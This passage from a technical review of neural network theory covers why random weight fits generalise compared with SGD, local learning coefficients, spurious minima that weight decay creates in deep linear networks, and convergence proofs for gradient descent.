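apart from logarithmic factors. The extra factor d is there because small changes to the weights can have effects that grow exponentially with depth. The bound also grows with W, so it can't explain why wider networks often predict better.

Their result extends to wrong labels. The proof adds narrow spikes to the small network, each of which reproduces one wrong label and affects few other inputs. But if a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong, the bound ends up at roughly W times that fraction, so at W = 1,000, one wrong label in a thousand makes the bound trivial.

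### Training without gradients

If good generalisation comes mostly from the architecture, methods that never compute a gradient should also find networks that generalise well. Huang, Emam and colleagues ran an early test in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, training an image network with 11 gradient methods and 2 others. All 13 generalised far better than a linear model.

Chiang and colleagues ran guess and check itself. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, to separate two classes of MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. They drew each weight uniformly from (−1, 1) and used training sets of 2 to 32 images. The random fits reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD, even though they could also find weights that fitted the training set and misclassified 10,000 test images. The training sets could not be much larger, because random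 guesses at 32 binary labels are all correct only once in about 4 billion attempts. For larger sets, they used searches that improve the weights by trial and error. These gave similar accuracy, though they acknowledge that such searches do not test the volume hypothesis directly.

One weakness of the comparison is that Chiang and colleagues included only networks with similar training losses after rescaling the weights. They note that SGD does much better without this restriction. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found another weakness in the choice of starting weights. They produced 2,000 networks with each method from 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights from (−1, 1), average test accuracy was 83.6 per cent for SGD and 82.8 per cent for guess and check. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners normally use,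 SGD reached 96.3 per cent.

Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient become tiny as soon as SGD classifies every example correctly. Training then almost stops while the margins are still small. Guess and check avoids this problem because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network doesn't change its decisions. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from random fits, it improved nearly all of them. With so few examples, then, the networks that SGD finds are unusually good and occupy a small part of the volume of solutions that fit the data.

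However, the counting argument guarantees very little for so few examples. With 32 examples and ε = 0.1, the bound e^(−εn)/p is below 1 only if p is above 4 per cent. Peleg and Hein's results are strong evidence against the claim that a typical fit to a few dozen images is as good as a trained one, but they do not show what happens with more data.

### Gradient descent compared with Bayesian sampling

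The counting argument applies to gradient descent only if gradient descent finds functions roughly in proportion to their volume. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), tested this on several standard networks and datasets by comparing two probabilities for each function f and training set S:

- P_SGD(f | S), the probability that SGD, run until it makes no training errors, ends at f;
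- P_B(f | S), the probability that randomly drawn weights compute f, given that they make no training errors.

The second is the posterior probability in Bayesian statistics, with the distribution of the random weights as the prior. If two functions fit the data and random weights produce one a thousand times as often as the other, its posterior probability is also a thousand times as large.

A tiny fraction of the functions had most of the probability under both SGD and Bayesian sampling, and the two probabilities correlated well for those functions. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD is not the main source of the preference for simple functions, although it differs from Bayesian sampling in secondary ways. Peleg and Hein object that the approximation behind this conclusion requires infinitely wide networks.

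The counting argument does not require SGD to match random sampling closely. If SGD reaches each function at most K times as often as random sampling does, its probability of failure is at most Ke^(−εn)/p. For K = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.05, about 280 more examples are enough to offset the factor of K. The guarantee also holds if SGD does much better than random sampling.

Both probabilities depend on the distribution of the random weights. In the ten-layer product, drawing the weights from (−3, 3) instead of (−1, 1) lowers the probability that the product is within 0.01 of zero from 98 to about 5 per cent. "Most of the volume" therefore has no meaning without a specified distribution. Weight decay amounts to choosing one. Sampling weights with probability proportional to e^(−ℒ_λ/T), where T is a temperature, multiplies the factor for the training loss by e^(−λ‖θ‖²/(2T)). This is a Gaussian prior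 with variance T/λ for each weight, so stronger weight decay gives more probability to small weights.

### The volume near one minimum

The total volume of good solutions is hard to measure in a large network. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, instead describes the volume around a minimum, even one where the Hessian has zero eigenvalues. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For the loss w², these weights satisfy |w| < ε^(1/2), so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/2). For w⁴, they satisfy |w| < ε^(1/4), so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4). At ε = 10⁻⁸, the volumes are 0.0002 and 0.02, so the second is a hundred times larger.

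The exponent is the *local learning coefficient*, which Lau and colleagues introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). It is ½ for w² and ¼ for w⁴. In general, for small ε,

V(ε) ≈ Cε^r (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where r is the coefficient and m is called the multiplicity. (The literature writes λ for r.) Both examples have m = 1, while the loss (w_1w_2)² has r = ½ and m = 2 at the origin. Halving ε divides the volume by about 2^r, so, as *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains, r measures how much more information it takes to specify the weights when the tolerated error halves.

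The coefficient differs from sharpness. Replacing w² by 100w² makes the minimum a hundred times as sharp and divides the volume by ten, but leaves the exponent at ½. The coefficient also stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes.

At an ordinary quadratic minimum, every weight contributes ½ to r. If the minima form a smooth valley, only the directions across it contribute. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) calculates r for a tiny network that compresses six inputs into two numbers. One solution represents five of the inputs, with r = 7 and a loss of 0.069. Another represents all six, which fixes three more parameters, with r = 8.5 and a loss of 0.048.

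If the loss is a negative log-likelihood, Bayesian sampling with n examples weights each setting by about e^(−nℒ). Summing these weights around a zero-loss minimum gives a total of order n^(−r). For n = 10,000, the total is about 0.018 for w² and 0.18 for w⁴, so the sampler ends up near the second minimum ten times as often. When the losses differ, the advantage of a lower loss grows in proportion to n, but the advantage of a lower r grows only with log n. The sampler can therefore favour a simple solution with a slightly worse fit when data are scarce, then shift to the better-fitting solution as n increases.

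Weight decay can change the coefficient. For w⁴ + (λ/2)w², the quadratic term dominates once ε is well below λ², and r becomes ½. The exponent also leaves out the constant C, which matters at any realistic ε. According to *Almost Bayesian* (2025), in practice one must also choose the size of the neighbourhood, and enlarging it can lower the coefficient but never raise it. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the local volume itself and finds that overfitted networks have smaller neighbourhoods. This agrees with the volume hypothesis, though it compares individual neighbourhoods rather than the total volumes of good and bad solutions.

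### More examples and wider networks

Pakman and colleagues overcame the limit of 32 examples by using the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics, which takes a random walk through the weight settings. The more often the walk visits a combination of training and test accuracy, the less likely the algorithm is to accept another move there. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the corrections made to the acceptance probabilities give the relative volume of weight settings with each combination.

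They applied it to networks whose weights are all −1 or 1, with training images from ten classes. For their smallest network, which has 75,958 weights, the most common test accuracy among random fits and the average after gradient descent were:

| Training images | MNIST, random fit | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random fit | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
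| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap between random fits and gradient descent shrinks from 30 to 13.5 percentage points on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Pakman and colleagues take this as a sign that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows. However, on MNIST, random fits make 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. Random fits improve greatly with more data, but only the Fashion-MNIST results are good evidence that they are catching up with gradient descent.

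Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, report stronger support for this view from larger training sets. They confined the weights to a finite range and estimated volumes on four tasks with methods from molecular dynamics. At low training loss, the most common kind of network generally predicted better than networks trained by SGD and similar methods. The advantage was larger in narrow networks and had faded by a width of 1,000.

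Peleg and Hein likewise found that SGD improved and reached larger margins as they widened their networks, while random fits stayed about as accurate and as easy to find. Added depth made random fits worse, and SGD either got worse too or stayed the same. They attribute this effect of depth to the architecture. However, random fits did improve with width in the binary networks of Pakman and colleagues, and in matrix factorisation, guess and check provably generalises worse as width grows and better as depth grows.

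The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), Fan, Sandlund and Ko trained networks with additional correctly labelled examples and then measured the volume of the resulting minima on smaller training sets. Minima that generalised well also existed for the smaller sets, but their volume was relatively small, so training on those sets rarely found them. Adding data made their relative volume large. This is expected under the counting argument, because each new example rules out more of the bad functions. Suppose functions with a test error of 20 per cent start with a billion times the volume of the true function. Each example leaves, on average, 80 per cent of that volume, so the two volumes are equal after about 93 examples, and after 200 the true function has about 24 billion times as much volume as the bad functions.

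## How depth changes the minima under weight decay

One view holds that bad minima are rare, and another that weight decay puts the lowest point of the objective at a simple solution. Training benefits from both only if weight decay does not create bad minima. It creates none in linear networks with two layers, but even a tiny amount creates at least one when there are three or more. It does, however, remove nearly all the non-strict saddles in these deeper networks.

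### Solving the network made of L numbers

The objective is (m − w_L⋯w_1)² + (λ/L) Σ w_i². Let P be the product of the weights. Setting the derivative with respect to w_j to zero and multiplying by w_j gives

(m − P)P = (λ/L) w_j².

The left side is the same for every j, so at a stationary point all the weights have the same absolute value a. For m > 0, the stationary points are therefore zero and the points with P = a^L and

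L a^(L−2) (m − a^L) = λ.

With two layers, m = 3 and λ = 4, the equation becomes 2(3 − P) = 4, so P = 1. The weights are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and the objective is 8 at both points, compared with 9 at zero. Setting w_1 = w_2 = s near zero gives an objective of 9 − 2s² + s⁴, which falls as s moves away from zero, so zero is a strict saddle and every local minimum is global.

With three layers, the equation is 3a(3 − a³) = 4, which has two positive solutions, a ≈ 0.46 and a ≈ 1.245. If all three weights equal s, the objective starts at 9 for s = 0, rises to about 9.27 at s = 0.46, falls to about 7.35 at s = 1.245 and then rises again. At the global minimum, the product of the weights is about 1.93. Zero is now a spurious minimum. At s = 0.1, for example, the data term has fallen by only 0.006, while the penalty has risen by 0.04. Gradient descent with small steps from equal weights below 0.46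 shrinks them all to zero, so the network's output no longer depends on its input.

The same calculation for other depths, still with m = 3, gives:

| Layers | Product at the global minimum (λ = 4) | Lowest value (λ = 4) | Equal weights below this collapse to zero (λ = 4) | λ above which zero is the global minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 8 | none | 6 |
| 3 | 1.93 | 7.35 | 0.46 | 5.15 |
| 4 | 2.35 | 6.55 | 0.59 | 5.66 |
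| 10 | 2.83 | 4.95 | 0.78 | 7.31 |

In this example, adding layers brings the product of the weights at the global minimum closer to the target of 3. It also widens the range of starting weights from which gradient descent fails to reach that minimum.

The last column follows from a threshold that Kamber and Parhi derived for every depth. With three layers, zero is the global minimum when λ exceeds 3(m/2)^(4/3), which is about 5.15 for m = 3. At exactly that value, products of 0 and 1.5 both give an objective of 9, so the global minimum jumps from 1.5 to 0 as λ rises past it. With two layers, the best product is 3 − λ/2, which shrinks steadily as λ increases and reaches zero at λ = 6.

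A weaker penalty shrinks the region of collapse, but much less in deep networks. For small λ, the boundary is at roughly

a ≈ (λ/(Lm))^(1/(L−2)).

At λ = 0.1, the boundary is about 0.011 with three layers and about 0.49 with ten. Lowering the ten-layer boundary to 0.1 would require a λ of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. With 50 layers and λ = 10⁻⁴, the boundary is still 0.74. These figures are for equal weights. When the weights differ, a large one can make up for a small one.

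Common initialisations for wide layers roughly preserve the size of the signal from layer to layer. That corresponds to weights near 1 here, so such runs usually start above the boundary. Residual connections avoid this trap. If each layer multiplies its input by 1 + w_i instead of w_i, the product at w = 0 is 1, and the data term there has a slope of −2(m − 1) in every weight. For m = 3 the slope is −4, so zero is not a stationary point.

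### Why a quadratic penalty suits two layers

The change between two and three layers comes from how the output and the weight-decay penalty scale with the weights. In a homogeneous L-layer network, multiplying the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L and the penalty by c². The exponents are equal with two layers, but with more layers the output shrinks faster than the penalty as the weights approach zero. *Global Optimality in Tensor Factorization, Deep Learning, and Beyond* (Haeffele and Vidal, 2015) analyses this mismatch for a much wider class of models.

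This makes zero a local minimum in every such network with three or more layers, and a spurious one unless it is also the global minimum. For a convex loss, weights of norm ‖θ‖ can reduce the loss from its value at zero by at most C‖θ‖^L, where C depends on the data and the architecture. The penalty adds (λ/2)‖θ‖². The objective is therefore higher than at zero for all nonzero weights with ‖θ‖^(L−2) < λ/(2C). The argument holds for every positive λ, for deep nonlinear networks, and for both squared error and cross-entropy.

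The models that Haeffele and Vidal studied are sums of parallel parts, such as the neurons of a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Haeffele and Vidal also proved that if the penalty and the output scale with the same exponent, any local minimum where all of one part's weights are zero is a global minimum.

In a two-layer network, we can use an idle neuron to check whether any addition to the network would lower the objective. Giving the neuron weights of size ε changes both the loss and the penalty in proportion to ε², to leading order, so whether a tiny addition helps depends only on its direction. If no tiny neuron lowers the objective, no larger one does either, because the loss is convex in the network's output. This check fails with three or more layers, because a tiny addition always raises the penalty by more than it lowers the loss, even when a large one would lower the objective.

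The second theorem does not require any part to be idle at the start. If there are more parts than numbers to fit, a path that never rises leads from any setting of the weights to a global minimum. For 1,000 examples with one output each, 1,001 hidden neurons are enough. But the path may have level stretches, so the theorem does not show that gradient descent follows it.

Changing the penalty could restore the match in deeper networks. In the network made of L numbers, replacing w_i² by |w_i|^L makes the lowest objective for each product p equal to (m − p)² + λ|p|, whatever the depth. With m = 3 and λ = 4, the best product is then 1, and zero is no longer a minimum.

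This has two drawbacks. First, with three layers, the objective near zero falls only as 9 − 2s³ along the line of equal weights, so zero becomes a non-strict saddle that descent leaves slowly. Second, the preference for products of exactly zero stops growing with depth, and that growth gives deep linear networks their strong preference for low rank. The mismatch of exponents therefore produces both the spurious minimum and the low-rank preference that supporters of weight decay value.

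Haeffele and Vidal predicted that balancing the exponents could substantially improve deep networks. Their theorem applies only to deep networks made of parallel subnetworks, one of which has all its weights equal to zero, whereas an ordinary deep network counts as a single subnetwork.

### All the minima of a deep linear network

For matrices, Chen and colleagues found every stationary point of

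‖Y − W_L⋯W_1‖² + (λ/L) Σ‖W_i‖²,

where Y is the target matrix. This is the problem of training a deep linear network with squared error when the input data are orthogonal, meaning that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal scale. Their analysis also allows a different penalty strength for each layer.

At every stationary point, all the layers have the same singular values, and the product has singular directions in common with Y. The problem then splits into copies of the one-number problem, one for each singular value y of the target. Each copy has either the solution a = 0 or a positive solution of L a^(L−2)(y − a^L) = λ. For three or more layers, the pattern of choices determines the type of the stationary point:

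- It is a local minimum if the network keeps the r largest singular values of the target, uses the larger positive solution for each, and sets the rest to zero.
- It is a strict saddle if the network uses the smaller positive solution anywhere, or keeps a singular value of the target while dropping a larger one.
- It is a non-strict saddle if the network keeps the largest singular values in order but the two positive solutions coincide for one of them.

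A local minimum is global when each choice is also the best one in its own one-variable problem. If the weight decay λ is small enough and the layers are wide enough, local minima exist at every rank from zero up to the rank of the target.

Dropping a large singular value while keeping a smaller one gives a saddle, because rotating the retained direction towards the dropped one improves the fit. The rotation doesn't change the size of any layer, so the penalty stays the same. If only the smallest singular values are dropped, no such rotation lowers the regularised loss. Recovering one of them requires growing a new direction from zero, which raises the loss at first for the same reason as in the one-number problem.

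For example, let Y be a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, and take three layers and λ = 1.3. The objective has local minima of ranks zero, one and two, where its values are 10, about 3.61 and about 3.68. The rank-one minimum is global, and the other two are spurious. The point that keeps only the entry 1 is a strict saddle, where the objective is about 10.07. If λ falls below about 1.19, the rank-two minimum becomes global, but descent can still stop at the minima of ranks zero and one.

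Two positive solutions coincide only when

λ = (L²y/(2L − 2)) · (y(L − 2)/(2L − 2))^((L−2)/L)

for some singular value y of the target. In the example, these exceptional values are about 1.42 and 6.13. For every other positive λ, each stationary point is a local minimum or a strict saddle. The penalty therefore removes the non-strict saddles of deep linear networks for almost every λ, but creates spurious minima in exchange. The origin shows both effects, since it is a non-strict saddle at λ = 0 and a local minimum at every positive λ.

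With two layers there are only global minima and strict saddles, so depth, not the penalty alone, is responsible for the spurious minima.

### One best product and one sharpness

Kamber and Parhi also found that the global minima all share one product except in the rare case where the target matrix has a singular value exactly at the collapse threshold. With three layers and λ = 4, that threshold is about 2.48, and 0 and 1.24 are equally good replacements for a singular value there. Singular values below the threshold become zero in the best product, so if all of them are below it, the whole product is zero.

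They checked the collapse by running gradient descent for 5,000 steps on two random target matrices, using three layers for a 25 × 30 target and four for a 50 × 50 target. The trained product went to zero once the penalty strength λ exceeded the threshold. For each λ, they had to search extensively over training settings because runs could also stop at spurious minima. The experiment therefore confirms where the global minimum lies but does not show that an ordinary run finds it.

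Weight decay also changes what flatness can select. Without the penalty, perfect fits such as (1, 1) and (4, ¼) in the two-weight network differ greatly in sharpness. Kamber and Parhi proved that, with the penalty, the Hessian of the regularised objective has the same eigenvalues at all the global minima of the one-number problem, apart from the tied cases. When the weights at the minimum have absolute value a > 0, L − 1 of the eigenvalues equal 4λ/L and the remaining one is

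2L a^(2L−2) + 4λ/L − 2λ.

For m = 3, λ = 4 and three layers, there are four global minima, because the product stays positive when two of the three weights change sign. The eigenvalues at each minimum are about 5.33, 5.33 and 11.74. They are the same at all four because flipping two signs leaves the objective unchanged and maps one minimum onto another.

For matrices, Kamber and Parhi prove only a lower bound on the trace of the Hessian. But Chen and colleagues' description of the stationary points implies that global minima with the same product differ only by rotations that leave the objective unchanged. These rotations also preserve the Hessian's eigenvalues, so in this model a preference for flat minima does not favour one global minimum over another.

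The step size can, however, determine whether gradient descent settles at a global minimum or a spurious one. In the three-layer example, all the eigenvalues of the Hessian at zero equal 2λ/L, or about 2.67. Gradient descent can settle at zero for any step size below 0.75, but at the global minimum only for step sizes below about 0.17. At η = 0.3, a run can settle only at zero, which is the worst minimum. This is because large steps make gradient descent more likely to settle at flat minima, and the flattest minimum here is the one at zero, where the network has learned nothing.

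### Which minimum a run reaches

With small steps and no noise, the starting weights determine which minimum a run reaches. A small enough λ helps to avoid minima whose rank is too low, because the run fits the data before the decay has much effect. Wang and Jacot note that it does not help to avoid minima whose rank is too high, which in matrix completion can fit every known entry and fill in the others wrongly.

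Their theorem that SGD can jump to a lower rank but never back depends on the same mismatch of exponents. In a network with three or more layers, the gradient from the data on a small singular value shrinks faster than the singular value itself, while the decay shrinks only in proportion to it. Below a certain size, the decay exceeds the gradient from any training example.

The network with three weights shows why noise cannot reverse this. Suppose λ = 0.1 and each step uses a different target between −6 and 6. If no weight exceeds 0.005 in absolute value, the data can push the largest weight outwards at a rate of at most about 0.06 times its size, while the decay pulls it inwards at about 0.067 times its size, so no sequence of targets can make it grow. With two layers, the push and the decay both shrink in proportion to the weights, so small weights are trapped in this way only if the penalty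 is strong.

Many theories of SGD replace its noise with random perturbations of fixed size. Under that approximation, a run can move between any two minima and spends most of its time at those with a low objective. Wang and Jacot argue that the approximation is misleading here, because the real noise near a low-rank minimum is too weak to raise the rank again.

A test of the theory used a 2 × 2 matrix with ones on the diagonal, a known entry ε in the lower left corner and a missing entry in the upper right. Setting the missing entry to 1/ε gives a matrix of rank one. For small ε, gradient descent almost always ends at a rank-two solution instead, with a small number as the missing entry.

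One run, with ε = 0.25 and three layers, used SGD with strong weight decay and a large step size. At around step 2,000 the network's output jumped to rank one. Copies of the network from different times were also trained further with weak weight decay and small steps, so that they could fit the known entries. Only the copies from after the jump filled the gap correctly. Other runs alternated between the two settings, and all the jumps came in the periods of strong decay and large steps.

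The jump does not lead to the global minimum of the final objective. With three layers, the penalty is proportional to the sum of σ_j^(2/3) over the singular values σ_j. The rank-one solution, which fills the missing entry with 4, has a single singular value of 4.25 and a sum of about 2.62. The best rank-two solution fills it with about 0.5 and has a sum of about 1.98. Both fit the known entries almost perfectly under weak decay, so the rank-one solution has the higher regularised objective. If the true matrix has rank one, SGD reached the correct solution by leaving a lower minimum for a higher one. This supports the view that the training path determines which solution is reached, although it does so only with weight decay.

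Wang and Jacot show that the same mechanism can reduce the rank too much. If SGD runs for long enough, it ends near solutions of rank one or less, even if the true rank is higher, so training has to stop at the right time. Their proof also assumes that SGD draws each training entry independently. In practice, most training goes through the whole dataset in random order before repeating an example, which limits how long a run can keep drawing the same few entries. For some problems, this may rule out the jumps that the proof relies on.

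### Nonlinear networks

No comparable classification exists for deep nonlinear networks. The main feature known to carry over is the spurious minimum at zero, which follows from Haeffele and Vidal's argument. Weight decay also changes the flat regions of spurious minima where the whole last hidden layer of a ReLU network is inactive. The data contribute no gradient there, so if the penalty covers the biases too, each step shrinks every weight and bias by the same factor. The regions then contain no minima away from zero, but a run that starts deep inside one drifts to zero and still learns nothing.

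Most of the detailed results concern one hidden layer. Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*, studied ReLU networks whose output is the sum over hidden neurons divided by a constant α. They proved that zero is the only global minimum for sufficiently wide networks if the weight-decay strength λ falls more slowly than 1/α as width increases.

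A neuron with inner weights u and outer weight v contributes at most |v|‖u‖/α to the output, per unit of input length, and adds at least λ|v|‖u‖ to the penalty. Each unit of output therefore adds at least about αλ to the penalty, however many neurons produce it. Each unit of output can reduce the loss by only a limited amount, so once αλ is large enough, any nonzero output adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss. For a network with 1,024 neurons and α = 1,024, the critical λ is of order 0.001, multiplied by a factor that depends on the data. Above it, the network collapses because the penalty is too strong, as the two-weight network does above λ = 6, and not because of a spurious minimum.

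Their experiments show that the optimiser also matters. They trained networks of this kind on a small yacht-resistance dataset and on the MNIST digits. When λ was larger than 1/α, SGD drove the weights to zero, as the theorem suggests, but AdamW did not. This may be because AdamW applies its decay separately from the rescaled gradient, and so does not minimise the regularised objective.

That explanation does not cover a second experiment on the yacht data, in which Eshima and Yamada added the penalty to the loss and used ordinary Adam. The weights again stayed away from zero, although zero was the predicted global minimum and SGD reached it. They leave the cause open. Even in a network with one hidden layer, then, knowing the global minimum is not always enough to predict where training ends.

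For networks with a single input, they also described the set of global minima exactly. Without weight decay, the set is unbounded, and in a wide enough network its dimension is two less than the number of weights. Weight decay that is not too strong forces the inner and outer weight of each neuron to have the same absolute value. This bounds the set and roughly halves its dimension. In a network with 100 neurons and 200 weights, the dimension falls from 198 to 98. The set remains connected except at the smallest widths, so one can still move between any two global minima without raising the objective.

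For more general inputs, Kamber and Parhi describe a 2025 result by Boursier, Bowditch and co-authors on ReLU networks with one hidden layer and weight decay. The space of weights divides into regions, and within each region every neuron is active on a fixed set of training examples. If the network is sufficiently overparameterised, almost all of these regions contain no spurious minimum.

The few remaining regions could still contain many bad minima and attract many runs, so the guarantee does not imply that almost all local minima are global. It is relevant mainly when the starting weights are large. One likely reason is that neurons with large weights change direction slowly, so the run stays near the typical region where it began. With small starting weights, neurons turn quickly and can move into untypical regions.

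## What is proved about convergence in deep networks

Even if we know where the minima are, we still have to prove that gradient descent reaches one. For deep networks with smooth activations and weight decay, a short argument shows that the gradient goes to zero if the steps are small enough, whatever the width, depth, data and starting weights. Recent theorems are mostly refinements of this argument or attempts to remove one of its assumptions.

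### Small steps under weight decay

Suppose the training loss ℒ is never negative and has continuous second derivatives, as it does with tanh, sigmoid or GELU activations and the usual losses. Let θ_0 be the starting weights.

1. The penalty confines the run. Any θ whose objective is no higher than the starting value satisfies (λ/2)‖θ‖² ≤ ℒ_λ(θ_0), so it lies in a ball around zero of radius r = √(2ℒ_λ(θ_0)/λ).
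2. Curvature has a limit there. On the ball of radius 2r, the curvature of ℒ_λ stays below some number β and the gradient below some number g. If η is at most 1/β and at most r/g, a step from inside the smaller ball stays inside the larger one, and Taylor's theorem gives

ℒ_λ(θ_{k+1}) ≤ ℒ_λ(θ_k) − (η/2)‖∇ℒ_λ(θ_k)‖².

3. The objective therefore never rises, so the new weights lie in the smaller ball again and the argument repeats at every step.
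4. The total decrease cannot exceed ℒ_λ(θ_0). The squared gradient norms therefore add up to at most 2ℒ_λ(θ_0)/η, and the smallest one in T steps is at most 2ℒ_λ(θ_0)/(ηT).

The argument is weak because β can be very large. With a starting objective of 1 and λ = 0.01, r is about 14. For the loss (1 − w_L⋯w_1)², the curvature inside this ball reaches at least 44,000 with three layers and 2 × 10¹³ with ten. At the solution where every weight is 1, the curvature is 6 with three layers and 20 with ten. The guaranteed step size is therefore far smaller than a typical run could use.

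### From a vanishing gradient to a local minimum

The weights may not settle even if the gradient approaches zero. The minima of layered networks often form continuous valleys, and on some smooth functions descent circles a ring of minima forever, moving more and more slowly. This cannot happen if the objective is analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Networks with tanh, sigmoid or GELU activations have analytic objectives under squared error and logistic loss.

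Near a stationary point θ*, an analytic function satisfies the Łojasiewicz inequality,

|ℒ_λ(θ) − ℒ_λ(θ*)|^a ≤ C‖∇ℒ_λ(θ)‖, for some a < 1.

Let z be the height above ℒ_λ(θ*). Under gradient flow, dz/dt = −‖∇ℒ_λ‖², so

d(z^(1−a))/dt = −(1 − a)z^(−a)‖∇ℒ_λ‖² ≤ −((1 − a)/C)‖∇ℒ_λ‖.

The weights move at a speed equal to the gradient norm, so the distance they have left to travel is at most Cz^(1−a)/(1 − a). Because this distance is finite, the weights converge to a single point. The exponent a also affects how fast they converge. Near the minimum of w², a is ½ and z falls exponentially, while near the minimum of w⁴, a is ¾ and z falls only as 1/t².

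*Global convergence of the gradient method for functions definable in o-minimal structures* (Josz, 2023) proves a version for gradient descent with finite steps. The theorem requires a gradient without jumps, but otherwise covers a class of functions that seems to include every objective used in practice. If all gradient-flow paths stay bounded, small enough steps also give paths of finite length, and the weights converge to one stationary point. With a constant step size, the smallest gradient norm over the first k steps falls faster than 1/k. Weight decay keeps the gradient-flow paths bounded (step 1 above), so the theorem applies to smooth deep networks of any shape.

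Josz also proved that if every saddle is strict, the limit is a local minimum for almost every starting point, because descent avoids strict saddles. This sometimes works without a penalty, as in two-layer matrix factorisation, where every critical point is a global minimum or a strict saddle. Gradient flow there preserves a matrix version of w_1² − w_2², which keeps the paths bounded, so small constant steps lead to a global minimum from almost every start.

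Chen and colleagues' classification shows that, for deep linear networks with orthogonal inputs, all saddles are strict for almost every λ. Gradient descent with small steps therefore converges to a local minimum from almost every starting point, but with three or more layers that minimum may not be global.

In deep nonlinear networks, a tiny change to the penalty makes the saddles strict too. Let weight decay pull the weights towards a vector c instead of towards zero:

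ℒ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − c‖².

The stationary points solve θ + ∇ℒ(θ)/λ = c. By Sard's theorem, for almost every c the derivative of the left side is invertible at every solution. That derivative is the Hessian of the new objective divided by λ, so the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues at any stationary point. Every stationary point is therefore either a local minimum or has a direction of negative curvature, which means that every saddle is strict.

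With a randomly chosen c, however small, gradient descent with small enough steps therefore converges to a local minimum from almost every starting point. This almost completely settles whether gradient descent converges for smooth deep networks, but not how long it takes or how good the minimum is. For example, the spurious minimum at zero in homogeneous networks with three or more layers still exists and has only moved slightly.

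### Where the argument breaks

The first failure concerns ReLU networks, whose gradient jumps where a neuron switches on or off. Frei and Gu (2022), in *Proxy Convexity*, point out that standard results for smooth functions do not apply directly to them. Suppose a single neuron max(0, wx) has to fit the inputs 1 and −1, both with label −1. The neuron cannot output a negative number, so the best weight is zero. The slope of the loss has magnitude at least ½ on both sides of zero, so with step size η = 0.1, gradient descent ends up jumping back and forth across zero in steps of about 0.05. A smaller step size shortens the jumps, but the gradient's magnitude never falls below ½ unless a step lands exactly on zero.

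ReLU networks can also converge to a point that is not a minimum. Frei and Gu note that if the ReLU's slope at zero is taken to be zero, as is usual, then w = 0 is a stationary point for a single ReLU neuron even when a better weight exists. For example, with a single training example of input 1 and label 1, the data contribute no gradient when the weight is negative. Weight decay therefore shrinks any negative starting weight to zero, even though a small positive weight would give a lower objective. Half of all possible starts end at zero, so the guarantee for almost every start fails.

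The argument fails for large steps, even in smooth networks, because the objective can increase. For example, gradient descent on (1 − w_1w_2)² with η = 0.1 and both weights starting at 5 moves the weights to about −19 on the first step and beyond 1,300 on the second. A mild penalty does not prevent this.

If a loss has a non-strict saddle, the gradient can vanish and the weights can converge without reaching a minimum. For example, the function x³ + x⁴ has its minimum at −¾, but gradient descent with small steps from any positive starting point converges to zero, where the function is flat and still decreases to the left. Although not every non-strict saddle attracts so many starting points, ruling one out as a limit requires a separate argument.

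### A rate that needs neither width nor a penalty

Without weight decay, the weights may grow indefinitely, and the curvature with them. In *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, Mu and Klabjan (2026) deal with this by shrinking the steps as the weights grow. Their theorem covers fully connected networks of any width and depth, with one output, any data and any starting weights. The activations must be smooth, which allows tanh, sigmoid, softplus and GELU but not ReLU. The loss can be squared error or binary cross-entropy, among others.

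They first bound how fast the gradient can change. Between two settings of the weights, it changes by at most their distance times a polynomial of degree 2L − 2 in their norms, up to a factor that depends on the loss. They then use the step size

η_t = 1/(ρ(1 + √ℒ(θ_t)) Σ_{i=0}^{2L−2} ‖θ_t‖^i),

where ρ depends on the architecture, activations, loss and data. The smallest squared gradient norm in T steps is then of order 1/T^(1/L). One can derive this exponent from S, the sum of the step sizes so far:

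1. Each step lowers the loss by at least η_t‖∇ℒ‖²/(2L), so the sum of η_t‖∇ℒ‖² never exceeds 2Lℒ(θ_0).
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total distance travelled is then at most of order √S. Once S is large, ‖θ‖^(2L−2) is at most of order S^(L−1), and the next step size is at least of order 1/S^(L−1).
3. A sum that grows by at least this much at each step reaches order T^(1/L) after T steps. The smallest squared gradient norm is at most 2Lℒ(θ_0)/S, which gives the rate.

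Halving the bound takes 2^L times as many steps, or 1,024 times as many with ten layers. The constants are also large. For a four-layer network whose widest layer has 512 units, ρ is at least 10⁹, so the guaranteed step size is below a billionth.

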